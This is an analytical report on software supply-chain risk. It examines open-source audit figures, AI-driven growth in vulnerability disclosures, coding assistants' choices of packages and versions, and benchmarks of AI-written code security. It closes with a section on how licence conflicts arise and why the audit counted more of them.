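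These percentages also do not show how many severe flaws a codebase has, because a product with fifty counts the same as a product with one. Sonatype, which sells tools for managing open-source components, measured the number per application. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Enterprise Applications Carry 4.31x More Critical and High Vulnerabilities* that Sonatype found more than four times as many critical and high-severity vulnerabilities per application as before AI-driven development accelerated. The median age of unresolved vulnerabilities had fallen by 59%. Teams could be fixing severe flaws faster and still have more of them, which would be compatible with Black Duck's falling percentages.

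### AI as a finder of flaws

The catalogue has grown much faster since the audits ended in October 2025. Epoch AI's monthly figures can be grouped into years that match the audit period.

| Year to October | New CVE records | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 37,463 | |
| 2025 (the audit period) | 46,710 | +25% |
| 2026 | 97,275 | +108% |

There were 17,223 new records in November 2026, up from 3,009 in November 2025. In July, APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) relayed a forecast of roughly 66,000 for the year, but the total passed 100,000 on 13 November, according to *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026).

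Vulnerability disclosures were rising before AI could find many flaws. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026) reported that CVE submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST, the US standards agency that adds details such as severity scores to CVE records, responded by limiting that work to the most serious vulnerabilities. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* also found that growth was accelerating before the recent AI models were released.

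Early in 2026, the main cause was still administrative. In *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, Gamblin (2026) traced more than half of the growth between January and April to GitHub, which was giving CVE numbers to flaws it had already described in its own advisories. GitHub issued 4,313 numbers in those months, compared with 785 a year earlier. AI had discovered less than 1% of the flaws. Many of the new numbers cover libraries, so they matter for open-source audits, but they won't all raise Black Duck's count. Black Duck writes its own advisories, including for flaws without CVE numbers, so it may already have been counting some of these flaws.

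AI-assisted discovery then grew rapidly. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find security flaws on its own, and gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing. OpenAI started a similar programme in May. Epoch AI (2026) looked at 21 major software makers and open-source projects to exclude less reliable reports. Those 21 published about 2,500 high- and critical-severity CVEs in July, five times the highest monthly figure before the Mythos announcement. Epoch AI attributes part of the increase to easier discovery, and notes that more people may also have started looking for flaws.

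Estimates of AI's share of vulnerability discoveries vary widely, partly because a CVE record need not mention the tool that found the flaw. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reported that the security company VulnCheck could attribute 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of 2026, about 3% of Epoch AI's total for those months. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reported that by November VulnCheck's Josh Bressers believed AI was driving "a majority of what we're seeing", although VulnCheck credited only 442 CVEs to Anthropic. The 3% is a minimum based on explicit credits from an earlier period. Bressers's estimate is a judgment, but it is plausible given how closely the surge followed the new models.

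More CVEs will probably be published. Poireault reported that only 126 of more than 23,000 Project Glasswing findings had become CVEs by July. Some findings will turn out to be duplicates or harmless, and others may never get a CVE number.

These discoveries include flaws in the kinds of component that Black Duck's auditors look for. VulnCheck found that the Apache Software Foundation, whose projects include the Tomcat web server, was publishing over 170% more CVEs. A researcher used AI to help find one of them, CVE-2026-34197, in the messaging software ActiveMQ. The number of CVEs fixed in the Linux kernel has also risen, from about 500 per version throughout the 6.x series to nearly 2,000 in the version under way in September 2026, according to it-daily's *Linux Kernel Approaches 2,000 Reported Vulnerabilities per Version* (2026).

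Cornelißen reported that, according to VulnCheck, the share of known flaws that attackers actually use has held steady at about 1.4%. With twice as many known flaws, that means twice as many exploited flaws to prepare for.

If the next OSSRA covers the year to October 2026, its auditors will have compared codebases with a vulnerability catalogue that gained more than twice as many records as it had the year before. Part of any rise in the average would come from AI finding old flaws, regardless of who wrote the code. Black Duck could separate this effect from real changes in software by checking both years' component lists against the same version of the catalogue. Any remaining difference would come from changes in the codebases or in which customers asked for an audit.

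## How coding assistants add risky packages and write flawed code

The OSSRA audits can't show what coding assistants contribute to a product's flaws, but researchers have tested assistants directly and examined the changes that assistants propose to real projects. Some of this research covers the packages that assistants add, and the rest covers flaws in the code they write, which Black Duck's count leaves out.

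### From a request to an installed package

When the assistant in the calendar example imports dateparser, the package manager needs the library's exact name in a registry, the public store of a language's packages (mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript). The package manager may also need a version number. A language model that can't look these up has to supply them from patterns in its training data, and it can get either one wrong.

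| What the model supplies | Possible fault | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The choice of library | It was common in the training data but isn't the best choice | The product gains a library with a long record of flaws |
| The package name | No such package exists | Installation fails, unless an attacker has registered the name |
| The version of a new package | It was current when the training data ended | Installation succeeds and may bring in flaws that have since been fixed |
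| The version to upgrade to | It doesn't exist, or has flaws of its own | Installation fails, or the product swaps old flaws for new ones |

An assistant that works as an agent has ways to avoid these faults. It can query the registry, and if an installation fails, it can read the error message and try again. It can also leave out the version number, in which case the package manager normally installs the newest release. Most of the alarming figures about AI and packages come from models that couldn't query a registry or install packages, so they don't apply directly to agents.

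### Popular libraries

Black Duck writes that coding assistants tend to suggest popular libraries because these appear most often in training data, and that popular libraries often have longer vulnerability histories. It lists this as one cause of the rise in vulnerabilities but gives no data on which components assistants chose.

Even if assistants prefer popular libraries, the effect on safety is unclear. Popular libraries have long records of known flaws partly because many people look for them, while an obscure library may have a clean record only because nobody has checked. An assistant that chose the obscure library would lower the OSSRA's count but might still make the product less safe. A library's past flaws also add nothing to the count if the assistant installs a version that fixes them.

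Some evidence suggests that coding agents use a wide range of libraries. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 pull requests (proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or reject) by five agents, including Claude Code, Copilot and Cursor. The agents imported 3,988 different external libraries, whereas earlier research found that models working without a project kept to a small set. Twist and Zhang suggest that access to the whole project broadens an agent's choices. Some of the variety probably reflects earlier choices by people, since an agent editing existing code will often import what the project already uses.

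Agents rarely added a library that was new to the project. Twist and Zhang found new dependencies in only 1.3% of the pull requests, 2,128 in all, and many were testing and development tools. If that rate is typical, agents contribute little to the growth in components.

But in another study of the same collection, *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) counted 53,277 dependency changes by agents and classed 45% of them, about 24,000, as additions. They included more languages and about a quarter more pull requests, but that is unlikely to explain an elevenfold difference. The two teams probably defined a new dependency differently. The claim that assistants are filling products with components depends heavily on how often agents add libraries, which is still unsettled.

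### Outdated versions

A model learns version numbers from text that ends at a certain date, and older versions have had more time to appear in tutorials and forum posts. Suppose the developer asks for moment.js and the assistant writes version 2.29.1 into the manifest. The package installs without an error, and the calendar now has CVE-2022-31129, a slow date-parsing flaw that version 2.29.4 fixed.

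Singla and colleagues checked whether each package version that a pull request added or updated had a vulnerability that was already disclosed at the time of the request. This was true of 2.46% of the versions that agents chose and 1.64% of those that people chose. A fixed version was already available in 87% of the agents' cases.

The agents' mistakes were also harder to fix. Of the vulnerable versions they chose, 37% needed a major upgrade to reach a safe version, compared with 13% of those chosen by people. Major upgrades are the most likely to break other code. Agents may often pick versions from old release lines, which would explain the difference.

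Singla and colleagues also report that agents introduced 924 vulnerable dependencies and fixed 826, leaving the projects slightly worse off. People introduced 659 and fixed 1,975. This contrast is weaker than it looks because the two groups seem to have been doing different work. Human pull requests averaged nearly ten dependency changes, compared with 1.6 for agents. Many of the human ones may have been routine updates, which are often meant to remove old flaws. People also introduced about 10 vulnerable dependencies per hundred pull requests, compared with about 3 for agents. Singla and colleagues say they don't know whether the tasks were comparable and treat the human figures only as context.

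The fairest comparison is probably per version chosen. By that measure, agents were about 1.5 times as likely to pick a vulnerable version, though more than 97% of their choices had no known vulnerability at the time.

### Advice on upgrades

Developers also ask assistants which version of an existing component to move to. Sonatype, which sells a database and tools for this decision, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on 36,870 components from companies' applications. For each one, the model received the package name and current version and had to recommend a target version without looking anything up. Sonatype's *From Guesswork to Grounded* reports that 27.76% of the recommended versions did not exist.

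The model's stated confidence was a good guide to its accuracy. It invented 47% of the versions it recommended with low confidence and 1.7% of those it recommended with high confidence. But it reported high confidence in fewer than 4% of cases, so a developer who followed only those recommendations would rarely have had any advice.

An invented version number is usually harmless because the package manager can't find it and leaves the component unchanged. Outsiders can't exploit the mistake by publishing the missing version, since that requires access to the package's account. Real but unsafe versions do more damage. Sonatype found 345 components that GPT-5's advice would have made less secure. GPT-5 also recommended color 5.0.1, a release of a popular JavaScript library that attackers had altered to steal cryptocurrency.

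Newer models invent far fewer versions. Sonatype's *Making AI Software Development Safe at Machine Scale* describes a follow-up test of seven models, in which the best had a rate of about 1 in 16. The newest models in the test, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, date from late 2025 and early 2026. They were also more cautious, recommending no change for about a third of components, compared with 17% for earlier models.

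Sonatype presents this caution as a hidden danger because the most cautious models left 800 to 900 critical and high-severity vulnerabilities in place through "no change" advice alone. But it also reports that 93% to 95% of that advice concerned components with no known vulnerabilities, for which keeping the current version is often sensible. Claude Opus 4.6 was more cautious than Claude Sonnet 3.7, released a year earlier, yet its advice left fewer critical and high-severity vulnerabilities in place overall, about 4,100 compared with about 5,300.

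Better training can't give a model information about flaws disclosed after its training data ended. CVE-2025-55182, a flaw that lets an attacker run code on a web server without logging in, became public in December 2025. Four of the seven models recommended staying on affected versions of Next.js, a popular web framework.

Advice to upgrade can go wrong for the same reason. Three models recommended upgrading vLLM, a program for running language models, from version 0.4.0 to 0.6.3. Sonatype found that the upgrade would raise the number of critical and high-severity vulnerabilities from 5 to 16.

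### Where the 20% figure comes from

In November 2026 the security company CleanStart reported that only 20% of AI-generated dependency recommendations were both valid and free of known vulnerabilities (Mitchell, 2026, *Study warns AI software recommendations hide growing risk*).

CleanStart's 20% figure almost certainly comes from the security company Endor Labs. CleanStart compiled its report from published sources, and several of its other figures, such as 1,180 components and 581 vulnerabilities per codebase, come from the OSSRA. At Endor Labs, Plate and Compagna (2025) found in *State of Dependency Management 2025* that one in five dependency versions recommended by coding assistants was safe to use, while 34% didn't exist and 49% had known vulnerabilities. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *80% of AI-Suggested Dependencies Contain Risks* gives the vulnerable share as 44% to 49%, depending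 on the model, and defines a safe version in almost the same words as CleanStart. Subtracting the invented and vulnerable shares from 100% leaves 17% to 22%, which fits "one in five".

The 20% is therefore a 2025 result, and the two reports should count as one piece of evidence. That result is also far worse than the one Singla and colleagues found in real projects, where only 2.46% of agents' choices were vulnerable. Test conditions probably explain much of the gap. An agent working in a project usually discovers that a version doesn't exist when the installation fails, before it submits anything. Plate and Compagna themselves found that giving agents tools made their choices three times safer. The two teams may also have counted vulnerabilities differently.

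### Invented package names

An invented package name is more dangerous than an invented version because anyone can register an unused name. In an attack that security researchers call slopsquatting, an attacker can ask popular models thousands of programming questions, collect the nonexistent package names in the answers, and publish malicious packages under those names. When a model later suggests one of the names and a developer tries to install it, the package manager installs the attacker's package. Many packages can run code during installation, so the attack may succeed before the developer uses the package.

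Spracklen and colleagues did the first large study of how often models invent package names, testing 16 models released between mid-2023 and mid-2024. They generated 576,000 code samples and found 205,474 different invented package names. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026. They invented package names at rates from 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini). DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model in the group, had a rate of 4.8%, so the large gap between commercial and open models had gone, at least among leading ones. But the best of the five did no better than GPT-4 Turbo, the best model from 2024.

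Invented package names are easy to miscount because a library's name in code can differ from its name in the registry. For example, code that uses dateutil contains the line `import dateutil`, but the package on PyPI is called python-dateutil. Churilov counted some correct imports of this kind as inventions in earlier versions of his paper. In November he checked every name against the live registries, and correcting this and other errors lowered each model's rate of invented names by about a fifth.

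All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models. Registries already block some invented names. PyPI's security team reviewed an earlier, longer list and said 41 of its Python names could be registered.

Churilov also checked how many of the invented names someone had registered. After about six months, 25 of 2,282 names had become real packages. One had carried malware, which npm removed. He did not inspect the contents of 22 others, so the number of malicious packages could be higher. He also found at least 23 cases in which a model suggested a name that had been used for malware.

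These results show an opening that attackers had so far made little use of. They don't measure the risk for someone using an agent in December 2026, because Churilov tested models without look-up tools and stronger models have appeared since. The models also invented fewer of the packages they mentioned when the questions came from the programming forum Stack Overflow (2% to 3%) than when a language model had written the questions (about 5%).

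### PhantomRaven and Shai-Hulud

The PhantomRaven campaign is the most prominent attack security researchers have linked to invented package names. According to Koi Security, the company that exposed it, the attacker began publishing packages on npm in August 2025. The registry removed 21 of them that month, but the attacker uploaded another 80 in September and October. The packages looked harmless in the registry because they downloaded their malicious code from the attacker's server during installation.

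Infosecurity Magazine's *Npm Malware Uses Invisible Dependencies to Infect Dozens of Packages* quotes Koi's researchers as saying that AI models sometimes suggest packages that don't exist, and that "PhantomRaven created those non-existent packages." The claim is plausible, but the attacker could also have come up with believable names independently. Confirming it would require evidence that models had produced the names before the attacker registered them, and no independent test of this appears to exist. Proving that an assistant led a particular victim to a package would require further evidence, such as a record of the conversation.

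Assistants had no part in causing Shai-Hulud, the other major npm campaign that Black Duck describes from September 2025. The attackers used phishing to take over the accounts of real packages' maintainers, then published infected versions. The malware stole passwords and access keys from anyone who installed them. If it found npm credentials, it used them to infect the victim's own packages, so it spread automatically. The first wave compromised more than 500 packages, and a second wave in November compromised nearly 800.

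An assistant could still have recommended an infected package, as GPT-5 did with color 5.0.1, but a colleague or a tutorial could have done the same. Black Duck says 34% of the malicious packages it identified were hijacked versions of legitimate ones. The other 66% were malicious from the start and relied on tricks such as misspelled names. Black Duck gives no figure for package names that models invented.

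### Live look-ups and pinned versions

The obvious remedy for missing or outdated knowledge is to let the assistant look things up. The best independent evidence comes from *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), which compares several defences on eight models. Retrieval, which gives the model relevant reference material before it answers, cut the share of invented Python packages from 24.7% to 11.5%. The starting rate was high partly because the test included very small models, one of which invented nearly half the packages it named. Some defences that only changed how the model selected words raised the rate, in DoLa's case to 32.3%.

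Sonatype reports that live data on versions and vulnerabilities would remove 60% to 70% of the critical and high-severity vulnerabilities that remained after following advice from the seven models it studied. The benefit is probably large, but the exact figure is hard to assess because Sonatype used its own recommendations as the standard of comparison. It also gives two incompatible totals for the remaining vulnerabilities, about 4,100 to 5,300 and about 10,800 to 14,300, without explaining the difference.

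Sonatype also gave its look-up tool to GPT-5 Nano, a small and cheap model, and tested it on 397 difficult components. The share of invented versions fell from 88.9% to 6.8%. Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model, invented 32% of versions on the same components without the tool. The 88.9% figure is inflated because Sonatype picked more than half the components for GPT-5 Nano's earlier failures on them. The comparison with Claude is more informative, and suggests that on hard cases a look-up matters more than model size, though the larger model might have done better still with the same tool.

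Checking only whether a package exists won't stop slopsquatting. *PackMonitor* (2026) describes a method that monitors package names as the model writes them and aims to eliminate invented ones entirely. But once an attacker has registered an invented name, the package exists and passes the check. A safer tool would also consider how new the package is and whether anyone has reported it as malware.

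Pinning versions helps with a different problem, infected updates. A project that pins a component installs one exact version until someone changes it. During Shai-Hulud, a project pinned to an older, clean release would not have picked up the infected one automatically. But a pinned component also keeps its flaws, which is how products end up with ten copies of an old jQuery, so pinning is useful only alongside regular, checked updates.

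Twist and Zhang found that agents specified a version for 75% of the new dependencies they added, ranging from 47% in C# to 100% in JavaScript and Go. Earlier research found that chat models mentioned versions in only about 9% of conversations about libraries. But some of the agents' entries are ranges such as "1.0 or later", which allow new releases and so don't give the protection of an exact pin.

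The safest package may be one the project already has. If a calendar app already includes dateutil, a coding assistant doesn't need to add another library to read standard date formats. DepDec-Bench, a benchmark that Singla and colleagues are developing, has a sample task almost identical to this. An agent passes if it uses dateutil and fails if it adds a package or writes a new parser. Some of the benchmark's prompts include the rule "no new dependencies" and others omit it, which should show whether such instructions work. The researchers have not yet published scores.

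### Veracode's test of AI-written code

Looking up packages does not prevent flaws in the code an assistant writes itself. The most widely cited test of that code comes from Veracode, another company that sells security scanning. Its *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reports an average pass rate of 56% across more than 100 models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest pass rate in the summer 2026 data, at 68%.

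The test consists of 80 programming tasks in four languages. Each can be completed securely or insecurely, as Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025) explained when the first results came out. An automatic scanner then checks the model's answer for the relevant flaw. Such scanners examine code without running it, typically by tracing where data from a user ends up. The prompts don't mention security, and the models work without the tools or human review that a developer might add.

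The tasks cover four kinds of flaw, and Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives the average pass rate for each. The examples below show what each flaw would mean for the calendar product.

| Flaw | Example in the calendar | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | The code protects passwords with an outdated algorithm | 87% |
| SQL injection | Text typed into the search box becomes part of a database command | 83% |
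| Cross-site scripting | An event title contains a script, which runs in other users' browsers | 15% |
| Log injection | A user's text contains a line break and a fake entry for the server's log | 12% |

The 56% pass rate averages results for two flaws that models usually avoid and two that they nearly always produce. A test of only cryptography and SQL injection would have given a pass rate of about 85%, and a test of only the other two about 14%. The 44% failure rate applies to tasks that Veracode selected because they offer a chance to make one of these four mistakes, so it doesn't show that 44% of all AI-written code is insecure.

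Models may avoid SQL injection more reliably than cross-site scripting because the usual defense is a standard form of database command, which they can copy from many examples. Preventing cross-site scripting requires knowing which text came from a user and how the page will display it. Veracode also attributes the difference to how much the model needs to understand about the surrounding application. A short test task may leave out some of that information, so a scanner might fail a function even though another part of a real product would have made the text safe.

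Newer models have raised the average only slightly from 55% in Veracode's first report. Older models would slow any rise in an average over every model tested since the start, but six of the 11 models in the summer data scored between 50% and 53%. Veracode found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did modestly better, averaging 56% compared with 51% for the others. Models specialised in coding averaged 51% and general models 52%. Both figures are below the overall 56%, so they must cover a different set of models.

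These results predate the leading models of December 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The published results also don't include a human score on the same tasks, so they don't show whether an assistant writes less secure code than the developer it helps.

### Benchmarks with real attacks and studies of real projects

A scanner can misjudge code, so some researchers attack the finished program instead. BaxBench, an academic benchmark released by Vero and colleagues in 2025, tests models on 392 tasks that involve writing the server side of small web applications. It checks that each program works, then runs attacks against it. The attacks succeeded against about half of the working programs, which is close to Veracode's failure rate despite the different method. However, the models date from early 2025 or before, and the tasks are again ones where security matters.

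Real projects contain a much wider mix of work. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares pull requests by five coding agents with pull requests by people. It finds no type of flaw that was significantly more common in the agents' code, and two that were less common. Passwords or keys written into the code appeared in 0.9% of the agents' pull requests and 2.2% of the human ones. Code that unsafely runs text as a program appeared in 0.2% of the agents' pull requests and 0.8% of the human ones.

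These low percentages are consistent with Veracode's 44%, because most changes to a project don't involve a database command or a web page that displays text from strangers, and so give the programmer no chance to make those mistakes. In the same comparison, cross-site scripting and weak cryptography appeared somewhat more often in agents' code, but the counts were too small to rule out chance. Of the two results, only the one for cross-site scripting would fit Veracode's finding.

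The comparison with people also has limits, because agents and people may have received different kinds of task, and developers may correct an agent's code before submitting it. Still, this evidence is closer to everyday development than either benchmark, and it doesn't support the idea that agents' code is generally more vulnerable than people's. The benchmarks show only that a model working without human help often misses particular flaws.

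### Security instructions and automatic review

The easiest remedy is to ask for secure code. Veracode's prompts didn't do this, so its 56% figure doesn't measure how well it works. Vero and colleagues tested it in BaxBench and found that reminding models about security made their programs safer, but some models then produced fewer programs that worked. A specific instruction, such as telling the assistant to treat every event title as untrusted text, should help more than a general reminder, but the developer has to know about the danger to write one.

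Automatic review doesn't depend on the developer's knowledge. Veracode's test indirectly supports using it, because the scanner that identified the failures could find the same flaws in an assistant's output before release. The test can't show how many flaws the scanner misses, because code with a missed flaw counts as a pass. It also doesn't measure whether an assistant can fix the flaws the scanner finds without breaking something else.

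Some projects already combine automatic and human review. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Copilot's pull requests received an average of 4.0 reviews from automated tools and 3.6 from people. About half of Copilot's pull requests had review records, compared with only 5.4% of those by OpenAI's Codex. We can't tell from this difference how much review improves security, because the agents may have worked on different projects and tasks. A better test would give the same agent the same tasks with and without automatic review, then have people look for the flaws that remained.

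## How licence conflicts arise and why the audit found more of them

A component with no known flaws can still cause legal trouble if its licence doesn't allow what a company wants to do with it. By default, copyright law gives a program's author the sole right to copy and adapt it, so a company may reuse open-source code only as the licence allows.

### What each kind of licence requires

Permissive licences such as dateparser's require little beyond keeping their notices. Weak copyleft licences add requirements that cover only the component itself. Under the Mozilla Public License (MPL), a company that changes the licensed files must share those files but can keep the rest of its product closed. The GNU Lesser General Public License (LGPL) lets closed programs use a library if users can still replace the library with a modified version. This is easier with dynamic linking, where the program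 loads the library from a separate file when it runs, than with static linking, which copies the library into the program.

A strong copyleft licence such as the GPL covers the whole derived work. The Affero GPL (AGPL) extends the right to ask for the source to people who use the program over a network.

Most components have permissive licences. According to Black Duck, the MIT licence appears in 92% of codebases, Apache 2.0 in 90% and LGPL 2.1 or later in 48%. No version of the GPL is in the top ten.

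### GPL code in a closed product

A company that sells the calendar as a closed program for customers to install, with a GPL library in it, can either remove the library, publish the calendar's source code, or buy a separate licence if the library's author sells one. The database company MySQL sold such licences.

If customers only use the calendar through a website, the company never gives them a copy of the program, so the GPL's duty to share source doesn't apply. Black Duck's *Determining license risk*, part of the manual for its scanning product, rates components by how a company uses and distributes them. The ratings below are for dynamically linked components in a closed product.

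| Component's licence | Customers install the product | Customers use it online | Only employees use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | None | None | None |
| LGPL and similar | Medium | Low | None |
| GPL | High | Low | None |
| AGPL | High | High | None |
| Unknown | High | High | High |

The same GPL library can therefore be a serious problem in one product and harmless in another. A GPL tool that developers use only to build or test the calendar has no risk rating, because customers never receive it.

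An auditor has to know how a company distributes its software before deciding whether a component's licence is in conflict. Enterprise software, the largest group in the sample, includes many products that run only on the seller's servers. Black Duck doesn't publish how many codebases it treated as installed products and how many as online services. If more customers sold installed software in one year, the conflict rate could rise without any change in the components.

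### Open-source licences that clash with each other

Two components can also have conflicting licences even when the company is willing to publish its source code. Versions 2 and 3 of the GPL each require the whole combined program to be under that same version, so a company that distributes a program combining code under the two can't comply with both.

Most authors who use version 2 avoid this by adding the words "or any later version", according to *Various Licenses and Comments about Them* by the Free Software Foundation, which publishes the GPL. Developers can then use the older code under version 3 and combine it with other version 3 code. The Linux kernel doesn't offer that option, as the German open-source law institute ifrOSS explains in *When is GPLv2 used, and when is GPLv3 used?*, so nobody can add version 3 code to it.

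The clash between Apache 2.0 and version 2 of the GPL is less obvious, because Apache 2.0 is a permissive licence. But it has two unusual clauses. One ends a user's patent rights in the code if that user sues anyone over a patent the code allegedly infringes. The other requires anyone who offers a warranty on the software to protect its original authors from the resulting claims. GPL version 2 forbids restrictions beyond its own, and the Free Software Foundation considers both clauses to be such restrictions, so a distributor who combines code under the two licences must break the GPL by keeping the clauses or the Apache licence by dropping them.

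According to the Apache Software Foundation's *Apache License v2.0 and GPL Compatibility*, Apache-licensed code can be included in GPL version 3 projects, but GPL version 3 code can't be included in the foundation's projects. The resulting program would have to be under the GPL, and the foundation requires all its software to stay under the Apache licence.

The blog post *Fixing our Self Defeating Licence Compatibility Problems in Open Source* disputes that Apache 2.0 and GPL version 2 are incompatible in practice. It argues that the two Apache clauses serve aims stated in the GPL's preamble, which are to protect authors from blame for other people's changes and to keep patents from making free programs proprietary. On this view, the clauses are extra restrictions but too minor to break the licence, and a copyright owner would struggle to show a court any harm because the source code of both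 components is already public. The argument is reasonable, but the post concedes that only a win in court would prove it. A company buying another is unlikely to want that lawsuit, so an auditor still has good reason to report the combination.

### Components with no licence or a custom one

Black Duck detected no licence for 8% of components, or about 94 in an average codebase. Publishing code online doesn't give others permission to use it, so a company has no clear right to ship an unlicensed component. This is why the rating for unknown licences is high even for software that never leaves the company. Some of the 8% probably have a licence that the tools couldn't identify, and asking the author may solve the problem.

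Another 11% of components, about 130 per codebase, have a custom or modified licence, and a lawyer has to read each one. Some of these licences are a single comment, such as "do whatever you like with this". The Free Software Foundation advises that such a sentence probably means what it appears to mean in the United States, but that courts in many other countries are stricter and might not treat it as a licence.

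Black Duck reported in the 2025 edition that 33% of codebases had a component with no licence or a customised one. If 19% of components now fall into those groups, nearly every large codebase should have at least one. Either they are concentrated in a minority of products, or the two editions count them differently. Black Duck discusses these components separately from licence conflicts, so the 68% doesn't appear to include them.

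### What counts as a conflict

*About license conflicts*, in Black Duck's product manual, explains that the software breaks each licence into terms that permit, require or forbid something, and looks for cases where one licence requires what another forbids. For example, the GPL requires the company to disclose source code, which a closed product's licence may forbid.

Black Duck's *Managing project license conflicts* adds that the tool compares only components it has rated high-risk with the whole project's declared licence. If a reviewer changes a GPL component's recorded use from "dynamically linked" to "development tool", its rating falls from high to none and the conflict should disappear, even though the code is the same. For a copied snippet, the tool shows no conflict until a reviewer has confirmed the match. The auditors combine this product with internal tools and their own judgment,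 so their rules may differ. Unlike the tool in the manual, they also count conflicts between components.

Some apparent conflicts come from licences with exceptions. *Open Source, Hidden Costs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 80 papers on licence management, describes the GPL linking exception, which lets programs use a GPL library without taking on all the GPL's terms. But Black Duck's *Open Source Licenses* puts a well-known licence of this type, the GPL with the Classpath Exception, in the same family as the ordinary GPL. A closed product that links to such a library would therefore get a high rating for something the licence allows, unless a reviewer corrected the rating.

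Academic estimates of how common licence conflicts are vary widely. Xu and colleagues found incompatible licences in 73% of 1,846 GitHub projects, according to *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Cui and colleagues found conflicts in just over 25% of more than 16,000 popular open-source programs, according to Jahanshahi and colleagues. The studies covered different projects, but much of the gap is probably due to the rules each team used to define a conflict.

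A licence conflict reported in the OSSRA is a reason for a lawyer to review the product. It becomes a breach only if the company distributes the software in a way the licence doesn't allow, without an exception or separate permission.

### A large rise, but not a record

Every measure of conflicts in the Black Duck report went up.

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codebases with a conflict | 56% | 68% | +12 points |
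| The same, without conflicts between components | not published | 59% | |
| Mean conflicts per codebase | 69 | 104 | +51% |
| Median conflicts per codebase | 5 | 8 | +60% |
| Most conflicts in one codebase | 1,109 | 2,675 | +141% |

The rise from 56% to 68% is 12 percentage points, or a relative increase of 21%. Some coverage confused the two. Data Centre Solutions reported "a 12% increase" to 66%. The 66% apparently came from converting Black Duck's phrase "two-thirds" into a percentage.

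The 59% figure is new and probably the more useful one for a company's lawyers, because it covers only conflicts with the way the company intends to distribute its product. Another 9% of codebases had conflicts only between components. Without a comparable breakdown for the previous year, it's unclear which kind grew. The earlier 56% probably included conflicts between components, since Black Duck described them in the 2025 edition. If it didn't, the like-for-like rise would be only 3 points.

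Other earlier figures besides the first edition's 75% contradict Black Duck's claim of a record. ITPro's *Most open source software has security vulnerabilities* gives 85% for the 2017 edition. Synopsys (2018), then Black Duck's owner, reported 74%, and Synopsys (2019) reported 68%, the same as the current figure. According to Synopsys, the rate had fallen to 53% by the 2024 edition. Black Duck may have changed how it counts conflicts, in which case the old figures aren't comparable, but it doesn't mention any change. On the published figures, the 2026 result is a return to the 2019 level.

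Conflict rates for individual industries are as unstable as their vulnerability rates. Between the two Black Duck editions, the conflict rate fell from 61% to 52% in aerospace and transport and from 63% to 54% in computer hardware, while the overall rate rose.

### Testing the explanation

Black Duck attributes the rise mainly to the number of components, because each one may conflict with any of the others. A codebase with *n* components contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. The average number of components rose 30%, from 911 in the 2025 edition to 1,180 in the 2026 edition. This increases the number of pairs in a codebase of average size by 68%, from 414,505 to 695,610.

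The mean number of conflicts rose by 51%, from 69 to 104. If each pair had stayed as likely to conflict as before, the growth in pairs would have raised the mean to about 116. On this calculation, that growth is more than enough to account for the rise, even without a new source of conflicts such as copied AI output.

The number of possible conflicts grows quadratically with the number of components, which is much slower than the exponential growth Black Duck describes. Doubling the number of components roughly quadruples the number of pairs of components. Under exponential growth, each new component would multiply the number of pairs by the same factor, but here the percentage increase shrinks as the codebase grows. Adding one component to a codebase of 1,180 adds 1,180 pairs, an increase of less than 0.2%.

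The calculation depends on several things that Black Duck doesn't publish:

- **What it counts.** If Black Duck counts each component that conflicts with something, instead of each conflicting pair, the total should grow roughly in line with the number of components. A 30% rise would take the mean to about 89, leaving 15 of the 35 extra conflicts unexplained.
- **How components are spread.** Two codebases with 100 and 1,722 components have the same average as two with 911 each, but contain 79% more pairs. If the largest codebases grew fastest, the true number of pairs rose by more than 68%.
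- **Which codebases the averages cover.** In the 2025 edition, 44% of codebases had no conflicts. If the median of 5 covers all codebases, at most 6% had between one and four conflicts, which seems low. The averages may therefore cover only codebases with conflicts. In that case the mean across all codebases rose from about 39 to 71, or 83%, which is faster than the number of pairs.
- **Whether projects matter.** Components in separate products needn't be compatible, and the average codebase now has 3.0 projects, up from 1.7. Dividing the components evenly among them, with none shared, gives about 241,000 pairs within projects in the earlier year and 231,000 in the later one. If auditors look for conflicts only within a project, the number of pairs may have hardly changed. This probably understates the growth, partly because projects often share components.

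Growth in components is still a plausible main cause of the latest rise, but the averages can't confirm it. The conflict rate doesn't depend only on the number of components. The average application had 147 components in the 2017 edition, according to BetaNews' *Many business apps with open source code have unpatched vulnerabilities*, and 911 in the 2025 edition. Over the same period, the share of audited software with conflicts fell from 85% to 56%. The growth in components could have been outweighed by companies getting better at avoiding GPL code, or by Black Duck becoming stricter about what it calls a conflict.

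The evidence is weaker for Black Duck's more specific claim that "exponential growth in transitive dependencies" drove the 12-point jump. The number of transitive components per codebase rose 30%, from about 583 to 755, but the number of components that developers chose or copied themselves rose at the same rate, so the transitive share stayed at 64%.

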